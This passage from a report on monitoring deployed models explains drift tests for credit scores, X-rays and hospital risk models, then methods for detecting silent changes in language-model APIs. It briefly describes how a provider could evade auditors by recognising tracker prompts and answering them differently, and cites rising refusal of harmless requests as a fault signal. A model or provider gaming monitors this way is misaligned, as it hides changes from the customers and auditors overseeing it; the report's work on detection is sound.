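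Potgieter and colleagues simulated both problems. With 50 borrowers in ten bands and no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples, the level at which the bank is supposed to rebuild its model, even though the model was sound. With 500 borrowers and a real change equal to a PSI of 0.1, only 0.03% of samples reached 0.25. A larger sample brings the index closer to its true value, so a bank that acts only at 0.25 would almost always leave a moderate change alone.

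They propose that the bank decide how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any band, and then set an alarm threshold that accounts for the number of borrowers and bands. In the example, the low and high bands each shifted by ten points, twice that tolerance, although the PSI stayed below 0.1.

A better threshold would not help the PSI detect concept drift. When only the medium band's default rate changes, every band keeps its share of borrowers, so the PSI is zero. Even when defaults double throughout, the PSI is only about 0.003. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that measures like this can stay stable while inflation or higher interest rates make customers less able to pay.

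The PSI can also rise when risk has not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and many move into a higher band. The index shows that the distribution has moved, but staff have to find out why.

### Comparing X-rays from different months

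The PSI requires scores to be grouped into bands. For scores on a continuous scale, an operator can instead use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of cases at or below each score in the two windows and reports the largest difference. The test handles one variable at a time, so it is hard to apply directly to an input such as a chest X-ray, which has many thousands of pixels.

For images, researchers often use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, applied an approximate version to chest X-rays as follows:

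1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. Further formulas turn that list into 256 features.
3. Software averages the features of 200 reference images and of 200 new images, then measures the squared distance between the two averages.
4. It shuffles all 400 images into two random groups of 200 and measures the distance again. It does this 999 times.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) ÷ 1,000.

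If four of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.005, so the real distance would be very unusual if the groups came from the same source. The extra features in step 2 help detect changes that don't affect the average. Suppose a measurement was 50 in every image, and is now 20 in half of them and 80 in the rest. Its average is still 50, but the average of its square has risen from 2,500 to 3,400.

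*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of drift detection on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. It compared samples of 500 images from different months, combining each image's representation with a diagnostic model's outputs. The MMD test detected the change, though with a delay.

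The model's AUROC barely changed. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model may have performed well on the new images, but its AUROC covered 14 established conditions and not COVID-19, so it could not show that doctors now needed help with a disease missing from the model's list.

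Kore and colleagues also added patients of particular kinds to find the smallest change the test could detect. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed an extra 30% of patients aged 65 or over. The researchers could not explain the difference. The test also detected a 40% increase in men with 4,000 images, but with 500 it gave no clear signal at any level they tried. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

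Badea and colleagues asked how often such alarms correspond to harm. They altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and gave them to two public diagnostic models. A test on the representations raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, while a test on the models' outputs did so for 52%.

They then made six changes to the representations that could not affect a diagnosis. This is possible because the last step of each model combines the representation's 1,024 numbers into only a few outputs. If an output depends on the sum of two numbers, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second changes the representation but not the output. The test on representations raised an alarm for all six changes, and the test on outputs raised none.

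The size of the shift in the models' average predicted probability was the best indicator of whether their probabilities had become less accurate. Other signals worked better for other measures of harm, such as the loss of AUROC. The alterations were artificial, and neither model met the study's own quality standard, so a hospital should not expect the same percentages. An operator can still use the idea by deliberately making a harmless change and checking whether its monitor raises a false alarm.

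### Checking after every prediction

Unlike the tests above, which need a batch of cases, a sequential detector updates its result after each case. The Page–Hinkley test, for example, keeps a running total that rises when results are worse than expected.

Suppose a model has been wrong 10% of the time and the operator will tolerate 15%. The detector keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each wrong prediction adds 0.85 (1 − 0.15) and each correct one subtracts 0.15, but the total cannot fall below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 15.

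While the error rate is 10%, the total changes by an average of 0.1 × 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.05 per prediction, so it keeps returning to zero. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the total rises by an average of 0.15 per prediction and reaches 15 after about 100 predictions. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.05 and reaches 15 after about 300.

The full version of the test sets the expected error rate to the average of all results so far, rather than a fixed 10%. A very slow decline in accuracy can therefore raise this average, which makes the decline harder to detect.

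A detector that tracks errors needs the correct answers. The online course chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* mistakenly lists DDM, which tracks the error rate, among the detectors that work without them. Operators without correct answers can apply the same kind of running total to the model's outputs, such as the share of scans it flags.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for two commercial products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They used a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart, which is closely related to the Page–Hinkley test and allows for each patient's age and sex. Suppose a product normally flags a finding in 20% of similar patients. If the odds of a flag doubled, it would flag 33%. Each flagged scan adds ln(0.333 ÷ 0.2) = 0.51 to the total, because flags are more likely at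 the higher rate, and each unflagged scan subtracts 0.18.

The researchers set each threshold by simulating 5,000 series of scans in which nothing had changed and choosing a level that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them. The products' outputs were stable for most findings, with few alarms. The study replayed old scans from two British hospital trusts, so it could not show how well staff would respond to a live alarm. Several of its authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team collected one trust's data too late, so it could report these results only for the other trust.

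### False alarms from many tests

A credit or hospital model may use a hundred inputs, and an operator may want to test each of them for drift every day. If the inputs are independent and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator will get an average of one false alarm a day, and at least one on about 63% of days.

Real inputs are often correlated, as income and loan size are, so false alarms arrive in clusters, though they still average one a day. Overlapping windows also cause clusters. A daily test on the past 30 days shares 29 days of data with the previous day's test, so one unusual week can set off alarms for much of a month.

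The Bonferroni correction would divide the 1% significance level by 100, so false alarms would occur on no more than about 1% of days, or three or four days a year. But in a standard test of an average, a change would have to be about 50% larger to trigger an alarm. Kore and colleagues made no correction for repeated testing, so some of the alarms in their monthly results could be due to chance.

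Corrections like this limit only the alarms that arise by chance, not those caused by real but harmless changes, such as the six that Badea and colleagues created. A larger sample makes harmless changes easier to detect, as well as harmful ones.

Operators can reduce disruption by reserving drastic action for strong evidence. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for managing updates to medical AI, uses Bonferroni-corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to produce a drift score, with separate levels for minor drift and an alarm. It also checks each new version of a model on a fixed set of test cases. In a trial on archived sepsis data, its rules rejected any version that caught less than 65% of sepsis cases, whatever its drift score.

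### Late and missing answers

The most direct way to check whether a model still works is to compare its predictions with what happened. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, banks usually count a borrower as in default after three missed payments within 12 months, so they wait a year to see how a group of loans turned out. In the example of concept drift, the overall default rate rose from 5.5% to 7%. A bank that made 10,000 loans while it waited would have 150 more defaults than the model predicted.

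The correct answer for some predictions never becomes known. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant does not learn whether that person would have repaid the loan. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in medicine. A test result can affect whether a patient has a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, so doctors may never discover that a reassuring result was wrong.

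Hospitals can pay doctors to check a model's output on a sample of cases, but Kore and colleagues warn that the sample has to change as the patient population changes. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. Because 90% of its patients used to be men, the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month and finds an error rate of 9.2% on average. If 90% of the patients are now women, the true error rate is 18.8%, but the monthly check will still give 9.2% on average. Tracking the share of women among all patients would reveal the problem without doctors having to determine the correct answer for any case.

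Software can label cases more cheaply by reading doctors' reports, as it did for Kore and colleagues. But if doctors change how they write, the labels may become less accurate too.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Outcome data can mislead even when it is prompt and complete, because people act on a model's predictions. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without extra care. Doctors give all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents 20 of the 40 returns. The model's precision, the share of its warnings that come true, then appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although its predictions are as good as before.

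An operator that trusted the lower figure might withdraw a useful model. Retraining the model on the new records could also do damage. The records would show that patients with these readings usually stay well, so the new model might stop flagging them, and they would no longer get the appointments that kept them well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk for warnings of septic shock, and notes that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate.

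Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After the hospital retrains the model on cases like this, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient.

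*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple case that the usual measures of accuracy can improve while decisions based on a model harm patients. It gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. Suppose that when everyone is treated, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, compared with 40% of those with fast-growing tumours. A model predicts this correctly, so the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on those tumours, and without it only 20% of these patients survive for six months. The gap in survival between the groups has widened from 20 to 40 percentage points, so the model is better at separating patients who survive from those who die, and its AUROC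 rises.

Their proof assumes two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They also show that, in this setting, if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after its release, the model did not change those outcomes and was no use for deciding on treatment.

Random assignment can distinguish a bad prediction from a successful treatment. If the hospital chose at random which flagged patients got a follow-up appointment, 40% of those without one would still return, and the hospital could again measure the model's precision. But withholding care that works may be unethical. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or wards to use the model or not, then comparing how their patients fare. Such trials test whether the model helps people, but they are expensive and can take years. A different model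 could predict the outcome under a given treatment, but training one on ordinary hospital records requires strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### A risk score for US veterans

The largest of the recent studies, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined the US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, which ranks patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The study covered 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The researchers recalculated everyone's score for each December from 2016 to 2020, using the same version of the model, and compared the scores with what happened by the following March. The health service only began using this version in January 2019, so the results for earlier years show how it would have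 performed.

Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the model wrongly flagged 18,288 more people by the end of the period. They found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018, and most of the changes in the model's inputs coincided with the pandemic.

An operator that tracked overall accuracy would have missed this. By the study's figures, the model classified 89.9% of veterans correctly in both the first year and the last. Most of these were veterans it correctly left unflagged, who greatly outnumber those it flagged.

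The decline in precision seems to be mostly due to label shift. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the model always flags the top 10%. It caught about 48% of the cases in both the first and the last year. If it had caught exactly the same share, the drop in cases alone would have reduced precision to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also identified 19 inputs that had changed markedly, including hospital admissions and remote appointments, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift. Some veterans may have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic, so fewer admissions do not necessarily mean that veterans were healthier.

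The model's ranking of patients therefore held up fairly well, but its errors were still a problem for Veterans' health offices, which track how many high-risk patients receive palliative care. Among the high-risk patients who received it, the share the model had wrongly flagged rose from 61.2% in 2018 to 69.1% in 2020. Recalibration would not fix this, because it can raise or lower the predicted risks but usually keeps patients in the same order, so the same people would remain in the top 10%.

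### Whether updating the model helps

From 2014 to 2023, *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models that predict death, pneumonia and readmission after surgery. All three became less accurate. A monitoring procedure triggered two recalibrations of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. The recalibrations kept the predicted risks of death and pneumonia in line with actual rates but did not restore either model's accuracy. The readmission model recovered both its calibration and its accuracy.

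Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested retraining in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 and used a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to compare the model's outputs in 14-day windows with earlier outputs. An overall comparison did not detect a shift from the pandemic, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

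Retraining after a drift alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or not retraining at all. The best version used the previous 60 days of data. The researchers chose this and other settings by trying many options on archived records, so the benefit could be smaller at a hospital that has to choose its settings in advance. Longer training made the model lose useful patterns from older data.

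Subasri and colleagues found that some seemingly important changes had little effect. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, the monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did cause a shift, and the model became worse at predicting deaths among patients with respiratory diseases.

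### Why an operator might avoid looking

Even false alarms create work. If the operator with 100 inputs gets one a day and staff spend two hours on each, they will spend 730 hours a year on false alarms, or about 40% of a full-time job. A real fault creates more work, because the operator may have to retrain and retest the model, or stop using it and do its task by hand. Like a user report, an alarm also leaves a written record that the operator knew of a possible problem.

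The operator pays for drift detection, while much of the harm from an undetected fault falls on patients or loan applicants. A bank has a stronger reason to look for unexpected defaults, which cost it money, than for creditworthy applicants whom its model wrongly rejects. Those applicants borrow elsewhere or not at all, and the bank has no record of the business it lost.

An operator can also monitor a model in ways that are unlikely to find anything, such as tracking overall accuracy, testing small samples or repeatedly moving the reference window forward. Rao and colleagues report that validated monitoring methods are only beginning to appear, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline. This makes it hard for an outsider to call such choices wrong.

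Many operators may lack the means to monitor for drift. Luis and colleagues mention a shortage of specialist staff and uncertainty about who is responsible for monitoring. A hospital may expect the model's maker to do it, while the maker may have no access to the hospital's records. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, although several independent studies had found that it performed poorly. Some may have checked it on their own patients and been satisfied, some may have found switching too much trouble, and others may never have checked.

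## Detecting changes in language models served online

A bank can check a credit model by comparing scores and defaults from different months. Language models are harder to check because they write open-ended text. Two different answers to a question can both be good, and the same model can answer the same prompt differently because its choice of words is partly random. People also use one chatbot for recipes, legal letters and computer code, so no single outcome shows whether it is working, as missed payments do for a credit model.

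Businesses usually reach another company's model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model by name. The model's behaviour can change while the name stays the same. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models spot false citations, sent two Anthropic models the same prompts with the same settings in May and September 2026. Opus gave the same verdict on both dates for 90% of the citations, and Sonnet for only 75%. Randomness may account for some of the disagreement, but a business that relied on Sonnet's verdicts would have had no warning that a quarter of them might differ.

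### Who can look for a change

The provider that runs a model has the most evidence. It handles every request, knows when it changed the software and can send test tasks to a particular server. But privacy rules limit which conversations its staff can read. Rao and colleagues point out that a provider also may not know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company tells it.

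A business customer sees only its own requests, but it knows what a good answer looks like for its purposes. For example, a law firm can give the model contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed. If the results get worse, the firm knows that something has changed, but it usually can't tell whether the provider replaced the model, altered a setting or has a faulty server.

Outsiders such as academics have to pay for a model's answers like any other customer. They can't see users' real conversations or fix any faults, but they can compare many providers and publish the results.

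### Rerunning a fixed set of tasks

Giving a language model the same tasks every day or week and scoring its answers can reveal changes. This works best for tasks that software can mark, such as writing code that has to pass a test. The main problem is that scores vary by chance, so detecting small faults takes a very large number of tasks.

Suppose a system normally completes 80% of its tasks, and a fault lowers this to 77%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent tasks it needs in each period is:

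n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.03 is the size of the fall. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If every affected request had failed, a success rate of 80% would have fallen to 79.36%, and the operator would have needed about 62,000 tasks per period to detect the drop. Under the same assumption, about 180 tasks per period would have been enough at the fault's peak, when it affected 16% of requests. Detecting the real fault would have taken more tasks, since many of the affected answers were worse but not useless.

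Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It has since developed tests that better separate working from broken software, and it now checks for unexpected characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. This kind of check needs far fewer requests than a noisy evaluation, because a working system almost never makes the mistake. If a fault corrupts one answer in 1,000, 3,000 requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one corrupted answer.

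### What pairing and subgroups gain

An operator also needs fewer tasks if it uses the same ones in both periods and compares the two results for each task. Suppose 5% of tasks go from right to wrong after an update and 2% go from wrong to right, so the success rate falls by three points, as in the first example. With McNemar's test, which is based only on the tasks whose results changed, the operator would need about 610 tasks to detect this drop instead of 2,900.

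*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended comparing language models question by question in this way. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) used a version of McNemar's test on a model that had been quantised, meaning that some of its numbers were stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Accuracy fell by only 0.79%, but a result that extreme would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 comparisons.

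Pairing results by task helps only if the model is fairly consistent. If every attempt at every task had an independent 80% chance of success, repeating an old task would be no more informative than trying a new one. Averaging several answers to each task reduces this randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that random variation in the answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions, so averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than a single answer per task can.

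Testing subgroups separately makes it easier to detect a fault concentrated in one of them. Suppose a chatbot serves 25 languages equally, and an update lowers its success rate in one of them from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only 0.8 points, which would take about 40,000 tasks per period to detect. If the operator tests each language separately and applies the Bonferroni correction, it needs about 155 tasks per language, or 3,900 in total.

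In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild fault confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect the fault, but one that pooled all the topics never did, even when a strong grading model checked 30% of the answers. An operator still has to choose the right subgroups. For example, testing each language separately would not have isolated Anthropic's routing fault, which depended on the server.

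An average can also hide changes in individual tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on 300 instruction-following prompts rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the prompts became reliably worse and 11.3% reliably better. The upgrade would have harmed a business whose product depended on prompts like the ones that became worse.

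These versions were openly announced, and few customers could afford to collect 50 answers to every question. But asking only once is unreliable. In an earlier study of small open models, cited by Xu and Wu, this method missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose answers had not.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The best-known study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that they also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Only disagreement between versions above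 this baseline is evidence of a change.

Critics objected that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. For example, a new version might write the same correct code as before but put formatting marks around it. A test that tries to run the whole answer would record a failure, even though the model programs as well as before.

Xu and Wu measured an effect like this between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on instruction-following prompts fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format, so nearly all of the decline came from exact formatting. A format change can still break a customer's software, which is why Xu and Wu treat the strict score as their main measure. The objection therefore weakens claims that a model has become less intelligent, but not claims that an update has caused problems for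 its users.

Providers can also change how much a model reasons before it answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model served under the same name in June and August. In June it reasoned before 59% of its answers. In August the researchers found settings that brought the reasoning back, and with those settings the model reasoned before every answer. One component of the bias under study had halved while another had stayed exactly the same, so the change might not have shown in a single overall score.

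The 2023 study also compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. It showed that updates can change behaviour a great deal, but did not test whether a model changes when its provider says it has stayed the same.

### Comparing samples of answers

An auditor can look for silent changes without marking any answers as right or wrong, by testing whether two sets of answers come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind for Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models (the numbers that determine how they behave), so anyone can run an original copy and compare it with a commercial service. The test has four steps:

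1. The auditor sends 25 prompts, such as the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs, to the original model and to the service, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both.
2. Software compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character.
3. It adds the average number of matches within the first set to the average within the second, then subtracts twice the average number of matches between the sets.
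4. It repeats the calculation on sets of answers that come from the same source, to see how large the result can be by chance.

If answers from the same source match in six positions on average, and answers from different sources match in five, the result is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. The result would be about zero if the sources were the same. This calculation is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, which researchers also use to compare X-rays from different months.

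In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. It flagged 11, some of which differed from Meta's original about as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and says Together AI did not see the results before publication.

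The size of the difference in outputs was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming tasks, so a flagged service was not necessarily worse. For example, two services that both fail almost every task can still give very different wrong answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found further weaknesses. On smaller quantised models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is no better than its false alarm rate. Legitimate differences in the software that runs a model could also change the answers substantially.

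### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Newer tests get more information from each request. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that an auditor can monitor a model with these probabilities by sending it the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply.

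The probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process requests in groups. The auditor therefore collects several replies from each period, averages the logarithm of each token's probability, and measures how much these averages have changed. The auditor then shuffles the replies between the periods to see how large a change could arise by chance.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test for services that don't reveal token probabilities. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the response. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the tokens appears.

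If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token three times in a row, so three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. The researchers used five prompts, and the chance that an unchanged model would give three identical replies to each is about 0.1%.

The table compares these tests on small open models that the researchers had altered, for example with a little extra training. AUROC measures how well each test separates changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

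| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of answers (Gao and colleagues) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied tokens | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The last figure comes from a later experiment that covered more models and included some smaller changes, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The cheap tests also work on fewer services. Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned token probabilities. The near-tied prompts existed for at most 78% of the 131 services in the later study.

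These tests can detect a single step of extra training, which might make no difference to any user. They don't show what changed or whether the answers are worse. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using token probabilities as a first alarm that triggers a more expensive investigation.

A cheap test of the API would not catch every serious fault. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect the company's API, so such a test would have missed them. In August 2025, when one request in 125 went to the wrong servers, an auditor who sent 15 requests a day would have reached one of those servers about once every eight days.

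### Detecting a model that answers only some requests

A dishonest provider could make a swap harder to detect by sending only a fraction of its customers' requests to a cheaper model. A complete swap is fairly easy to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested services that pass requests on to other companies' models. With 250 requests per audit, it clearly separated honest services from all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute.

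*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with the harder case. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer's words are. An honest provider may use settings that make all its answers slightly more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shared shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unusual. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor simulates honest services with 16 to 19 combinations of settings.

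The researchers tested this on 26 services that they classed as honest based on documentation and a short test. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 cases, for less than $0.16 per audit. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, never detected the main substitutes at this 10% substitution rate when the researchers adjusted them to allow for the same honest variation.

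With ordinary user settings, the method never detected an older release of one model, supplied by the developer's own platform, when that release answered 10% of the requests. When the release answered 25%, the method detected it only 7% of the time. The method also needs a copy of the claimed model, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude or ChatGPT.

Auditors also have to decide which changes matter. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit designed to ignore small adjustments to a model's randomness. Whether it detects quantisation depends on the model and the prompts. Customers who only want the model they paid for may not care about either change, but those who want stable behaviour may.

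### What independent trackers have caught

Outsiders have tried to monitor commercial models continuously, but cost is a problem. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day on a fixed set of tasks. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Another tracker, run by MarginLab, measures Claude Code's performance on programming tasks. In early 2026, Hacker News user qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker had measured a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. In the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team acknowledged a fault that Anthropic had introduced on January 26 and removed on January 28.

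The tracker had therefore reported a decline in a month with a confirmed fault, but the fault probably explains little of the decline. If the 4% was an average over 30 days, a two-day fault would have had to lower the success rate by about 60 percentage points on those days to cause all of it.

A co-creator of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, criticised the tracker for running only 50 tasks once a day and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If Claude's true success rate were 80%, one day's result from 50 tasks would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The tracker could detect a lasting decline after several weeks, but it would miss most faults that lasted a day or two. Anthropic's account of the March and April faults does not mention an outside tracker.

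Researchers who look for any changes, not just worse results, have found more of them. In the study of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked.

The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. These alarms are plausible but unconfirmed. The researchers used a high threshold to limit false alarms, so they may have missed small changes.

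Over 23 days, the test with near-tied tokens found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one on January 29, 2026. This match clearly confirms that the test works, but it isn't evidence that a provider concealed a change, since Together AI had announced this one.

Longer records can help date a change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials, over 18 months. The size of one model's errors shifted sharply within a day, and the researchers traced this to a change in OpenAI's service on November 20, 2024.

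Providers can also make monitoring harder, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there but not on OpenAI's own API. A provider that recognised a tracker's prompts could also keep returning the old answers to those prompts while other users received new ones.

### Signals from everyday use

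A provider can get much larger samples from its own traffic. With a million conversations a day, it would collect 62,000 results in about an hour and a half. But nobody has marked these results as right or wrong, so the provider has to guess from what happens next.

| Signal | Possible fault | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Users edit more of the text | The answers contain more mistakes | Users want a different style |
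| Users ask for another answer | The first answer was bad | They want several versions to choose from |
| The model refuses more requests | It has started to refuse harmless ones | More people are asking for things it should refuse |
| Users leave sooner | They have given up | The first answer solved their problem |

A signal can also stay flat during a serious fault. A user who doesn't notice a false statement has no reason to edit it or ask again. Retries may even fall if the most dissatisfied users have stopped using the product.

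Changes in what people ask can also shift a monitored signal when the model has not changed. If users retry 10% of coding answers and 4% of other answers, the overall retry rate rises from 5.8% to 7% when coding grows from 30% to 50% of all requests. With millions of conversations, this increase would be highly statistically significant, but an alert based on it would be a false alarm.

An A/B test of an update avoids this problem, because both groups use the product at the same time and for similar purposes. Anthropic releases changes to small groups first, but it still missed the faults of August 2025. A small group provides less data, and a fault that appears only under certain conditions may not affect anyone in it.

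### When the grading model changes

Companies also use one language model to grade another's answers. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), measuring the quality of outputs, often with a grading model, is the most common way to monitor language model products for drift. Grading models can assess far more answers than people can, including those that no user complained about.

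But the grader may change too. If the average grade falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the product may be worse or the grader may be stricter. A company that wrongly blames the product might withdraw a good update, while one that wrongly blames the grader might leave a real fault in place.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example of an unannounced model change. Researchers repeated an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the grader. An effect that was strong in May 2026 had disappeared in June. They attributed this to an unannounced update, but they had only eight runs from each month and no confirmation from OpenAI.

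Li proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart. Before monitoring begins, people grade a fixed set of answers. The grading model then regularly regrades answers from this set, mixed in with its normal work. A fault in the product cannot affect these old answers, so if their grades move away from the human grades, the grader must have changed.

When the monitor detects a fall in the product's grades, it waits for a preset number of more answers to see whether the fixed set also triggers an alarm. If it does, the monitor attributes the fall to the grader. Both alarms are anytime-valid, like the betting-style test for user reports.

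Li tested this by replacing one Gemini grading model with another, as a provider might do without notice. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, which lowered the product's grades, the method correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. The usual industry approach, which repeats an ordinary statistical test on recent data after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

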